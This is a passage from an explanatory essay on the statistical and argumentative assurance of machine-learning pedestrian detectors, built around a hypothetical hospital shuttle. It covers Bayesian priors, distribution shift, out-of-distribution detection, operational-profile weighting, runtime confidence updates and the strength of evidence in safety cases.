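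Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will be like the past, which software updates and new routes make doubtful. Researchers have tried to extend conservative Bayesian inference to such changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes versions of the method that count operation before a software change towards confidence in the updated software. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions to 200 from the new ones raised confidence from 84 to about 90 per cent. Confidence then levelled off at a ceiling that depended on the assessor's prior figures as well as the amount of old data.

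### The argument from lack of understanding

All of these calculations need a prior, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can justify a high one for a neural network. Confidence that aircraft software has no faults comes from near-complete understanding of its hazards, how the design deals with each one, and how the code implements the design. This understanding is not possible for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that people can read.

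Reviewers can trace the shuttle's braking program back to its requirements, but they cannot do the same for the detector. Adding another objective to the existing 71 would not help, because those depend on a design that a reviewer can follow. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore abandon fault avoidance as the main strategy for such components, and they dismiss proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative.

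A second objection applies even to a well-understood network. Most networks make errors on their own test sets, and a component with known safety faults has a q of zero. The formula then reduces to e^(−rm), which is also zero for the worst-case r, so no amount of failure-free testing supports any prediction. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. Because their software has already contributed to deaths, the paper assumes a failure probability above zero from the start and aims for "safe enough" instead of perfection.

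This second objection is less conclusive than it looks. An error on one image is not by itself a safety failure, since under Claim 1.1 the shuttle's detector may lose a pedestrian in one frame out of five. The detector could make thousands of such errors and still never miss a person for long enough to matter. But hardly anybody would consider that very likely, and Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence in fault-freeness for cars that can drive anywhere.

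Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a weaker prior, which they call "quasi-fault-freeness". The assessor claims with confidence θ that the failure probability is at most some small number ε, rather than zero. Suppose the hospital is 90 per cent confident that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000, and the detector then passes 3,000 staged encounters, which take 15 days. The worst-case chance of it missing anyone in the next 3,000 encounters, a year's service for one shuttle, is about 5.5 per cent. If the hospital is only 50 per cent confident, the worst case rises to about 20 per cent. A detector that only just met the hospital's target of one miss in 10,000 would have a 26 per cent chance of missing someone in that year.

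On public roads, the weaker prior reduces the required test mileage by less. Bishop and colleagues report that Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would fall to 69 million for an assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) also concludes that assessing such vehicles requires very strong prior beliefs. It suggests that part of this confidence could come from separate safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, which are a form of guard.

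### A prior from verification evidence

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) tried to derive θ and ε for a neural network. They measured reliability by the network's generalisation error, which is the probability that it gets an input wrong when inputs occur as often as they do in operation. This equals the probability of failure on demand if every wrong answer counts as a failure. Their safety case uses evidence from development to justify some confidence that the error is below a bound, then uses failure-free operation to increase that confidence by conservative Bayesian inference.

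Zhao and colleagues give an example that starts from proofs of local robustness, which show that the network gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of a given input. They draw all possible inputs as points on a line and mark the stretch around each tested input that a verification tool has proved safe. If every point is equally likely to occur and ε is the fraction of the line left unmarked, the network fails with probability at most ε. This bound depends on the tool being correct and on every input in a marked stretch having the same correct answer as the tested input at its centre. The assessor expresses doubt about these assumptions as 1 − θ, which leaves confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε.

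The method is logically sound, but ε is hard to make small for images. If each dimension is divided into tenths, it takes 10 intervals to cover a line, 100 squares to cover a square and 1,000 cubes to cover a cube. The shuttle's camera images contain six million numbers each, so covering them this way would take 10 to the power of six million cells. Zhao and colleagues assumed that all images were equally likely only for illustration, and real street scenes occupy a minute part of that space. An assessor could weight coverage by how often images occur, but would then need to know the operational profile.

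Zhao and colleagues also divide the generalisation error into three parts, to show which stage of development might reduce each one:

- The Bayes error is what even the best possible classifier would get wrong, for instance because people disagree about whether a blurred shape is a person. Developers can address it only when they define the task and collect data.
- The approximation error is the gap between that ideal and the best network that the chosen architecture allows.
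- The estimation error is the gap between that best network and the one that training produced.

They suggest that developers aim for a "possible perfect" network, in which the last two errors are zero, and cite research on training methods that reach the best possible score on the training set. Even a perfect training score would not show that the estimation error is zero, because that error depends on all the inputs the network receives in operation. The Bayes error also remains, and for a pedestrian detector it might exceed 10⁻⁴ on its own.

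The statistical part of the framework assumes a frozen network, an operational profile that does not change, and demands that fail independently. Zhao and colleagues call changes in the profile a major challenge. They also have no rigorous way to set θ, and think it may take expert judgement and records of how often verification tools make mistakes. Robustness proofs were the only development activity whose effect on the error they could quantify. They planned to try the framework on real systems later.

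### What could replace understanding

A robustness proof is the most exact of the available substitutes, and the narrowest. It can show that a little camera noise will not make the network miss a particular pedestrian in a particular image, but it does not cover the same person in a wet raincoat, whose image differs in thousands of pixels. Zhao and colleagues accept that such proofs cannot by themselves justify a claim about a whole system.

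Generalisation bounds are theorems that limit a network's error on new inputs, given its error on the training data and how developers built and trained it. They limit only the average error over all inputs, including rare ones, and hold only if new inputs come from the same source as the training data. A bound that assumes nothing else about the task can't fall much below one divided by the number of training examples, so supporting a claim of one miss in a million would take millions of independent examples, about as many as direct testing.

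Interpretability comes closest to what Bloomfield and Rushby ask for, since researchers look for the mechanism inside the network. The leg detector that Burton and colleagues found gives an engineer a reason to test the network on people whose legs are hidden. But the network may contain other mechanisms, and a claim that it is fault-free covers all of them. Zhao and colleagues treat interpretability as one more quantity to estimate, measured by how often an explanation of the network's decision agrees with a person's. A network could score well on this measure and still be wrong about inputs that nobody has examined.

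Evidence about the development process requires no insight into the network. Strigini and Povyakalo propose that an organisation whose earlier products turned out to be fault-free may claim some probability that the next one will be too. Suppose a developer has made 20 detectors by one process, and each has handled 300,000 demands without a miss, enough to support a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ per demand. If all 20 met that rate, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 86 per cent of detectors from this process do. The record would take six million demands, twenty times as many as testing the new detector directly, but the developer could also use it for every later version. A developer that retrains its network each month might find this worthwhile.

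A prior could also come from evidence about earlier detectors, although a strict reading of Bloomfield and Rushby's argument requires it to come from understanding. The weakness of using earlier detectors is that the new one may not be typical of them.

### What "understanding" means and whether anyone can assess it

The argument also depends on how much understanding is enough. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account, in which people understand a topic when they hold a connected body of information that rests on fact and changes with the evidence, and can use it to reason and act. Collecting evidence is therefore not enough. The information does not have to be literally true in every detail, since engineers rely on models that leave things out and are "true enough" for their purpose.

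Bloomfield worries that people who write safety cases with AI tools may produce coherent documents that nobody understands. He mentions the illusion of explanatory depth, a known bias in which people believe they understand a mechanism until asked to explain it step by step. He proposes two documents as a remedy. An Understanding Basis justifies why the available understanding is sufficient for a decision, and in a Personal Understanding Statement each participant sets out what they understand so that others can challenge it.

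Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried this out on paper. One of their two scenarios involved a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. The decision-maker has to understand the decision, how it is framed, the system in its setting and the safety justification. For each of these, the person must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and must list any gaps in their understanding and whether those gaps matter. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all these abilities but did not give them to anyone. Their trial shows that assessors can write down what understanding would involve, but it does not yet show that a test can identify people who have merely read the file.

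A hospital manager could pass such a test without knowing anything about the detector's weights, for example by explaining why the safety case does not depend on the detector alone. This would help the hospital make a responsible decision, but somebody has to understand the detector itself to justify a value for q or θ. On Elgin's account, that person need not trace every weight, and a simplified model of the network could be enough if it were true enough about the network's failures. The developers could show that it is by predicting which pedestrians the detector will miss and which it will detect, and then staging both kinds of encounter.

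## The assumption that test data match operating conditions

Staged encounters support Claim 1.3 only if the staged pedestrians resemble the people the shuttle will meet in service. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes the general form of this assumption, that training and test data come from the same underlying distribution, as central to much of machine learning but rarely true in practice. Critics who press premise 4 go further and hold that nobody could verify the assumption even if it were true.

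### What the assumption requires

Let P(x) be the frequency of input x in service, which is the operational profile. Let Q(x) be its frequency in the test, and let m(x) be 1 if the detector misses the person in x and 0 if it does not. Then

miss rate in service = sum of P(x) m(x) over all inputs x

miss rate in the test = sum of Q(x) m(x) over all inputs x

Testers estimate the rate in the test and need the rate in service. The distributional assumption lets them treat the two as equal. It has five parts, and each can fail without the others:

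- **Same kinds of input.** Every kind of encounter that happens on the campus can also turn up in the test. If nobody stages a child on a scooter, Q is zero for scooters whatever P may be.
- **Same frequencies.** Each kind makes up the same share of the test as of service.
- **Independent draws.** Each encounter is a fresh draw. If 30 volunteers each cross in front of the shuttle 1,000 times, the 30,000 encounters include only 30 bodies and 30 ways of walking.
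- **Correct labels.** Somebody knows, for every encounter, whether a person was in the path.
- **A future like the past.** P stays the same for as long as the claim is meant to hold.

Not every mismatch changes the miss rate. The two rates differ by the sum of (P(x) − Q(x)) m(x), so only inputs that the detector misses contribute to the difference. The campus may have more red coats than the test track, but this doesn't affect the miss rate if the detector detects people in red coats as well as people in other coats.

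Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the probability in the formula for Claim 1.3 as a share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in the operating domain. He points out that the usual measured failure rate, failures divided by tests, can replace this weighted share only if all inputs are equally probable. He also thinks nobody can ever perfectly characterise the weights for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

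### How a change in frequency changes the miss rate

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 5 in 100,000 of the people it commonly meets, but 5 in 100 wheelchair users. Perhaps one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair on an ordinary street, and one in 100 on a hospital campus.

| Wheelchair users as a share of encounters | Misses of other people per 10,000 encounters | Misses of wheelchair users per 10,000 encounters | Total |
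|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The same detector appears in every row. It just meets the hospital's target of one miss in 10,000 encounters if the campus resembles an ordinary street, but its miss rate is five and a half times the target if it does not. Over a year of 3,000 encounters, that raises the expected number of misses from 0.3 to 1.65.

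A test that leaves out wheelchair users could hide this. The detector would miss 1.5 pedestrians on average in 30,000 staged encounters, so it would have about a 22 per cent chance of missing none. If it missed none, the 3/p rule would support a miss rate below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. That claim would be true for the people on the test track but not for those on the campus. If 1 per cent of the staged pedestrians had used wheelchairs, the chance of missing none would have been less than one in ten million.

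The same effect appears in measurements of real systems. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the easier set, about 87 per cent of the answers would be correct. With the opposite mix, about 59 per cent would be. The mixes in the evaluation are illustrative assumptions, because nobody had measured what users ask.

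### Why critics call the assumption unverifiable

Nobody can write P down for camera images, because nobody can list all the possible images. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace this difficulty to the lack of an exact definition of a pedestrian, without which developers cannot tell whether their data include every kind. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers hope a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, but that no strong method can guarantee it.

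A stated operational design domain does not supply the missing frequencies. "Campus route, daylight, up to 20 km/h" specifies where and when to test, but not how many encounters with wheelchair users to stage. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* argues that autonomous vehicles need probabilities within their operating domain as well as a list of possible scenarios. Without probabilities, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the test results would not reflect what a customer means by 99.9 per cent accuracy in the target domain, and testers and developers could disagree about the system even if both had done good work. The paper proposes a catalogue of everything that can occur in the domain, with the probability of each, so that testers can calculate when to stop, but someone still has to find those probabilities.

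Operating conditions can also change after the test. If the hospital opened a rehabilitation clinic beside the route, the share of wheelchair users might rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent in a week. Burton and Herd add that assumptions about inputs can become invalid when developers adapt the system to new tasks, or when experience in service reveals conditions nobody had considered.

### What statistics can check

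Frequency is the easiest of the five parts to check, provided that someone has named the kind of input. An observer who watches 3,000 encounters will see about three wheelchair users if their share is 0.1 per cent and about 30 if it is 1 per cent, and is unlikely to confuse the two shares.

Statistical tests can also compare a data set with a prescribed distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) does this for aircraft, to meet the expected objectives of EASA, the European aviation safety agency. The data must span the operating domain and follow the distribution prescribed for it. A variable can have data in nearly every interval of its range and still have badly wrong frequencies. The researchers first tried a chi-squared test, which compares the count in each interval with the expected count, but found it unsuitable for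 deciding whether the data were good enough. In very large data sets, such tests detect deviations too small to matter. For the time until two aircraft are closest, the researchers compared the data with a uniform distribution. A match would show that the data follow the prescribed distribution, but only records of real encounters can show whether aircraft in service follow it too.

Kinds of input that nobody has seen are harder to account for, but test data still give some evidence of how common they are. If no scooter appears in 3,000 encounters, the 3/p rule puts the share of scooters below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. There may be many such kinds, however, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their combined frequency by dividing the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the number of observations. If six kinds of pedestrian appeared once each in 3,000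 encounters, unseen kinds make up roughly 0.2 per cent of encounters. The estimate requires independent observations and an agreed way of sorting people into kinds. It also does not measure how often the detector would miss pedestrians of unseen kinds. If the detector missed one in ten of them, they would add two misses per 10,000 encounters, twice the hospital's total allowance.

Testers can check for dependence between draws where they suspect it, for instance by looking at whether misses cluster on particular volunteers. In service, dependence is normal. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* gives an illustrative log from a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene, in which an object is less than a metre closer in each successive entry. The paper acknowledges that independence is "only approximate, at best" for such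 data.

A second person can label a sample as a check, but both people may overlook the same figure in the same shadow. The labels must also be very accurate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, labelling errors are ten times as common as the misses the hospital wants to measure. Burton and Herd warn that labelling errors can be more common in some kinds of input than in others, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers often leave the labelling of huge training sets to another AI system.

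Data from service are also hard to label, because the system's own actions change what happens next. If the shuttle brakes and nobody is hurt, the outcome does not show whether it needed to brake. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* leaves errors in that judgement out of its calculations. It shows that a failure log that doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use it conservatively.

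No statistical test can check next year's profile, because the data do not exist yet.

### Limits on recognising unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can list the unfamiliar inputs in advance, a second program might recognise them as they arrive and stop the shuttle. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that a program cannot always learn to do this.

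In this setting, the learner receives examples only from the familiar distribution, but in service an unknown fraction of inputs comes from a distribution it has never seen. A method succeeds if its average error converges to the lowest error achievable by the functions available to it as the number of examples grows. It must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that might apply.

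An extended version by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, sets out when out-of-distribution detection can be learned. If any pair of distributions might apply, no method succeeds except in trivial cases. One reason is that the same image can be familiar under one distribution and unfamiliar under another, and the learner cannot tell from the training examples which case applies. Even without this overlap, methods based on ordinary neural networks fail if there are infinitely many possible inputs, because networks of a fixed size can represent only a limited variety of boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

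Digital images are finite in number, so this last theorem does not strictly apply to the shuttle's camera, but that makes little practical difference. In the simplest finite case, the theorem requires a method that can represent almost every possible way of dividing the images into familiar and unfamiliar. With six million numbers per image, no real network comes close to representing that many divisions.

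Garov and Chaudhuri looked for conditions that make the task possible. They confirmed that a lack of overlap is not enough, and disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper by showing that this holds even for a learner that may choose any function. But a method does succeed if every unfamiliar input lies at least some fixed distance from all the familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, the developers can calculate beforehand how many examples are enough. Without that limit the method still finishes, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

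These theorems rule out a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs, but they do not show that a particular detector would fail on a particular campus. Garov and Chaudhuri report that existing methods do reasonably well on standard benchmarks, and Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style. A shuttle developer who relies on such a detector therefore has to assume that inputs nobody has seen will be clearly different from familiar ones. That is plausible for a kitchen photographed by mistake, but much less so for a wheelchair user with a blanket over her legs, who looks much like a person sitting on a bench.

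### Looking for the causes of failure

Burton addresses the problem of the unknown distribution by studying why failures happen. In his causal model, limits in the training data or the network's design cause an insufficiency in the network. Certain inputs, which he calls triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency and produce a wrong output. The wrong output becomes a safety failure only if later processing does not correct it.

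The leg detector that Burton and colleagues found shows how this might work for the shuttle. Suppose the network relies heavily on seeing legs. Blankets, hedges and laundry trolleys are then triggering conditions, and engineers can count how often they hide people's legs on the campus. They can stage such encounters to measure how often the network fails, and how often the program that tracks people from frame to frame doesn't make up for the failure. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate of the miss rate from this cause. Burton's approach therefore needs test data to match operating conditions only in the features that affect the network, so the frequency of red coats no longer matters.

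He wants direct measurement of the failure rate combined with evidence about the network's insufficiencies and about the measures that catch errors in service. The resulting argument rests on a different assumption, that the engineers have found every important cause of failure. This is easier to discuss than whether two distributions over images match, and engineers can keep testing it by investigating each new failure. They cannot prove it, for the same reason that nobody can list every kind of input.

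Burton and Herd ask how much confidence each step of a safety argument deserves. They separate assertions about context (the conditions under which a claim holds), evidence and inference, and apply the scheme to a pedestrian detector that relies on out-of-distribution detection. The context is doubtful because engineers cannot define unfamiliar inputs without first defining familiar ones. The evidence is weak because unfamiliar inputs are rare, so engineers have to test on invented ones. The inference is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the network's failures come from unfamiliar inputs.

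They also use a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Its lower two levels cover randomness and statistical confidence, the third covers how complete the evidence is, and the fourth covers knowledge of the underlying structure. Thirty thousand clean encounters give a narrow confidence interval, which belongs to the lower levels. Uncertainty about whether the staged pedestrians resemble real ones belongs to the upper two, and more encounters of the same sort do not reduce it. This analysis shows where the argument relies on the distributional assumption and how little the test statistics support it, but it neither verifies nor weakens the assumption itself.

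### Weighting results by an operational profile

Testers who look for faults stage as many hard cases as they can, so their raw failure rate is a poor guide to the failure rate in service. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from testing meant to assess reliability. One test programme can serve both purposes if the developer records results separately for each kind of input and then weights them by how often that kind occurs in service. If the share of wheelchair users changes, the developer can recalculate the overall failure rate without new tests.

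With weighting, the hospital also needs only an upper limit on wheelchair users' share of encounters, not an exact figure. If they make up at most 1 per cent of encounters and the detector misses 5 in 100,000 other people, it will meet the target provided that it misses no more than about one wheelchair user in 200. Some 600 test encounters with wheelchair users, without a miss, would support that. They would take three days on the track, in addition to the tests with everyone else. The detector in the example misses wheelchair users ten times as often as this, so its developers would have to improve it first.

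At the extreme, the hospital could require a miss rate of one in 10,000 for each kind separately, so that how often each kind occurs would not matter. With 20 kinds, this would take 600,000 encounters without a miss, or about eight years at 200 a day, and somebody would still have to show that the list of kinds was complete.

Dong and colleagues carry the same idea down to very small regions of the input space, which they call cells. They make the cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell they estimate how often inputs from it will occur in service and what proportion of them the network gets wrong. The probability of misclassifying a random input is then

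(frequency of cell 1 × error rate in cell 1) + (frequency of cell 2 × error rate in cell 2) + …

The method gives an expected value and can also give confidence bounds. It treats the network as a black box, so developers can apply it to any trained classifier. Researchers have tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. It improves on the illustration by Zhao and colleagues, which treated all inputs as equally likely. It also estimates the proportion of wrong answers in a cell, whereas many robustness tools report only whether one exists.

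This method estimates a profile of operating conditions instead of assuming that test data match them, but it adds assumptions about the cells and their labels. The exchange is worthwhile for a few measurable variables, because engineers can check the profile against records and revise it. For camera images, almost all cells contain no data, so their estimated frequencies depend on how the statistical model fills the gaps between observed images. Dong and colleagues use the model to identify inherent difficulties in assessing deep learning components, and their safety argument depends on showing that each step of the estimate is rigorous.

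### Narrowing the operating domain

A developer who cannot learn how often each kind of input occurs can restrict operation to exclude some of them. The shuttle already does not run at night. It could also stop running in rain, avoid the clinic entrance, or run only when the paths are quiet. Each restriction leaves fewer kinds of input to find and fewer frequencies to estimate, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider dividing a domain into "micro" domains for a similar reason. They also suggest the most drastic restriction, running the shuttle on its own isolated track, where it would not need a sophisticated AI perception system.

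Burton and Herd cite a published safety case for a car's chassis-control function, in which the relevant properties could be established with high certainty because both the task and the learning method were simple. They conclude that a convincing argument may be possible when either the environment and task or the system's behaviour is well understood. When all of these are highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". On this view, a deep network that nobody can interpret may still be acceptable for a simple, well-defined task.

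Narrowing the operating domain makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but the shuttle must then recognise when it has left that domain. Conventional sensors can measure speed, position, light and rain, but no simple sensor can detect unusual clothing, such as costumes worn for a party on the children's ward. Narrowing works best for conditions that engineers can measure without the learned component, which mostly excludes people's behaviour and appearance. It can also make the mix of people less typical. For example, keeping the shuttle inside a hospital campus excludes motorways but raises the share of wheelchair users.

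### Revising the case in service

Developers can also commit to detecting when operating conditions differ from the test data, instead of claiming that the two will match. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a supporting claim in the safety case still holds. For example, a car might be required to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Frequent breaches by one car suggest a dirty sensor, while frequent breaches across the fleet suggest a fault in the design or the safety case.

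Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such measurements into changes in confidence. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, and with r successes and s failures the three quantities are

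belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

This gives a belief of about 0.956 and an uncertainty below 0.001. The formula for uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so the result would be just as low if all the cones had come from the wrong country. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the data set, which means the assumption that test data match operating conditions enters the calculation as a judgement.

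During operation, a monitor examines frames in windows of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A window with seven good frames and three violations gives a belief of 7/12, a disbelief of 3/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. The method first pools these values with the existing opinion, so clean windows slowly raise confidence. It then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from the latest window, so violations lower confidence at once, and by more than simple counting would. Herd and Heinemann chose to depart from Bayesian updating in this way because a violation calls for a quick response. In one simulated drive with violations, belief in the claim ended lower and uncertainty shrank. After a short drive at night, more of the uncertainty remained.

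The monitor could count missed cones because the simulator recorded where every cone was. Nobody has such a record of pedestrians on the campus, and a monitor that reliably noticed every missed pedestrian would be a better detector than the one it was checking. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, which future work is meant to relax, and its results depend on well-chosen thresholds. It no longer assumes that conditions will stay the same, but it does assume that a monitor will register a harmful change soon enough.

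How soon the hospital notices the change depends on what it counts. Suppose the new clinic raises the share of wheelchair users from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the shuttle meets 250 people a month. After four months, the hospital would have counted about ten wheelchair users where it expected one. The shuttle would miss its first pedestrian after about seven months on average, but the hospital would know only if someone recorded it. Since nine out of ten missed people get out of the way, the first injury would take about six years on average. Burton and Herd would have the operator restrict or withdraw the system when evidence contradicts an assumption, until a new argument is ready. A hospital that waits for injuries would run the shuttle for years at more than five times the permitted miss rate. Counting wheelchairs would reveal the problem sooner, but the hospital would have to know beforehand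 to count them.

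## Why more evidence is not always more confidence

A safety case can contain a great deal of evidence without giving anyone much reason to believe its claim, because evidence varies in strength as well as amount. Counting wheelchairs for four months, for example, would give the hospital better evidence about its shuttle than years of service without a recorded injury.

### How strongly a result supports a claim

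A test result supports a claim strongly if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E, the likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(E given C) / P(E given not C)

Bayes' rule gives the effect on belief, if we state belief as odds (a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1):

odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before seeing E × likelihood ratio

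If the ratio is 1, the evidence changes nothing, however much it cost to collect.

Suppose the hospital thinks the shuttle's detector is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the odds are 1. For simplicity, suppose also that a safe detector never misses anyone, while an unsafe one misses one wheelchair user in 20 and 5.5 pedestrians in 10,000 overall, as in the earlier example.

The developers film the campus for a morning, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all 1,000 images. But the images show only 18 people, and frames of the same person are so alike that the detector finds the person in all of them or in none. An unsafe detector would find all 18 people about 99 times in 100, so the hospital's belief that the detector is safe rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.99), which is 0.5025.

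The developers then ask 31 wheelchair users to cross in front of the shuttle, and the detector finds all of them. An unsafe detector would do this only about one time in five, since 0.95 to the power of 31 is 0.20. This result alone raises belief that the detector is safe from the initial 0.5 to 0.83.

| Test, with no misses | Chance that an unsafe detector passes | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass |
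|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images of 18 people | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.5025 |
| 1,000 images of 1,000 people | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| 2,900 images of 2,900 people | 0.20 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 31 wheelchair users | 0.20 | 5 | 0.83 |

Testing a thousand different people would have given much stronger evidence than testing 18, but still weaker than testing the 31 wheelchair users. At 200 encounters a day, the targeted test takes a morning, while an equally strong test of randomly chosen people takes about two weeks.

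### Evidence with a common cause

Two passed tests with a likelihood ratio of 5 each can have a combined ratio of 25, which would raise belief that the detector is safe from 0.5 to 0.96. The ratios multiply only if the tests are independent once we know whether the detector is safe. If an unsafe detector that passes one test is bound to pass the other, the second test adds nothing. This happens when the tests share a common cause that could make both results look good even though the detector is unsafe.

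Running a trained network on another input takes almost no effort, so a machine learning developer with weak evidence can easily produce more of the same. Four kinds of evidence are especially prone to this.

With simulated miles, the common cause is the simulator, whose inaccuracies recur in every mile.

Near-duplicate images from one recording session add little independent evidence. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 1,000 images in about half a minute, all with the same light and much the same people. If a developer splits these frames at random between training and testing, the test becomes even less reliable, because an unsafe network can pass by remembering near-copies of the test images.

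Several metrics computed on one test set share its images and labels. A developer might report recall (the share of pedestrians that the detector found), precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and the F1 score. The F1 score is calculated from the other two, so it adds no information. Recall and precision measure different things, but neither will reveal a problem detecting people who do not appear in the test set.

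It is harder to tell whether process documents are independent evidence, because they look so different from one another. When they share a weakness, it is usually a judgement that they all repeat. A data specification, a labelling guide, a test report and the minutes of a review may all depend on one engineer's opinion that the training images include enough wheelchair users. If the engineer is wrong, the documents can still be complete and agree with each other.

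### Safety work that could not have revealed the problem

The Boeing 787's batteries show how one weak piece of evidence can undermine the evidence built on it. In January 2013, two of the aircraft had battery failures within ten days, one of them in flight. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) traces the certification evidence back to a 2006 test. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit and concluded that the fault would not spread to other cells. The company did not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature, and it used a development unit instead of the final design.

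Thales, which designed the system containing the batteries, used GS Yuasa's figures in its fault analysis. Boeing used the Thales analysis in its safety assessment, which the American aviation regulator then reviewed. Boeing's assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. The two failures occurred within the first 52,000 flight hours. Four organisations endorsed the conclusion, but three of them relied on the work of the first. Rae and Alexander call this an "inverted pyramid".

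Probative blindness occurs when a safety activity gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Researchers looked for examples in official reports on four disasters: the Boeing 787 battery failures, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme. They listed the safety activities in each case and excluded any that were not carried out, were not meant to be informative, raised concern, or had no bearing on the accident. The remaining activities had left decision-makers' beliefs unchanged although a real danger existed.

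Some of these activities could have revealed the danger if people had accepted the results. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure rose again, which meant the seal was leaking. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of, measured the pressure in a different pipe and declared the test a success.

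A pass is weaker evidence of safety if developers can repeat the test and report only the pass. An unsafe detector passes the wheelchair test one time in five. If the developers can rerun the test with new volunteers, an unsafe detector has a 49 per cent chance of passing within three attempts and an 89 per cent chance within ten. A reported pass then raises belief that the detector is safe from 0.5 to only 0.67 with three attempts allowed, or 0.53 with ten, instead of 0.83 with one.

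Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage the problem, including strong prior belief in the system's safety and a schedule that leaves no time to fix anything the analysis finds. They present these as cautious hypotheses because they chose well-documented disasters and analysed them in hindsight. Their study doesn't show how common blind activities are when no accident follows.

Their test for blindness is also hard to apply before an accident. People who are already confident in a safe system will stay confident after a sound test, so unchanged belief does not by itself show that the test was faulty. An assessor has to ask how likely the same result would have been if the system were unsafe, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

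### Adding a second line of argument

If one argument depends on a doubtful assumption, developers can add another that does not depend on it. The safety case for the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B reactor had two such "legs", one about the quality of the development process and one about direct evaluation of the finished product. In *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) and a later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), Bloomfield and Littlewood examined how such diversity affects confidence.

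Their calculation starts with a single leg. Let α be the chance that the claim is false even though the evidence is good and the leg's assumption is true. Let p be the chance that the assumption is false, in which case they cautiously treat the claim as false too. The doubt that remains is at most

α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 0.1, doubt is at most 0.19, so confidence is at least 81 per cent. More tests of the same kind reduce α but not p. For simulated miles, p is the chance that the simulator misrepresents pedestrians in some way that matters. If that chance is 10 per cent, guaranteed confidence cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many miles are simulated.

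If a second leg has the same α and p, and r is the chance that both legs' assumptions are false, the limit on doubt becomes α(1 − r) + r. This follows Bloomfield and Littlewood in assuming that two sound legs give no more confidence than one. If r is 0.01, confidence rises from 81 to 89.1 per cent. If r is 0.05, it rises to 85.5. If the two assumptions always fail together, r equals p and confidence stays at 81. The second leg never lowers confidence in these examples, but its benefit depends on how likely the assumptions are to fail together.

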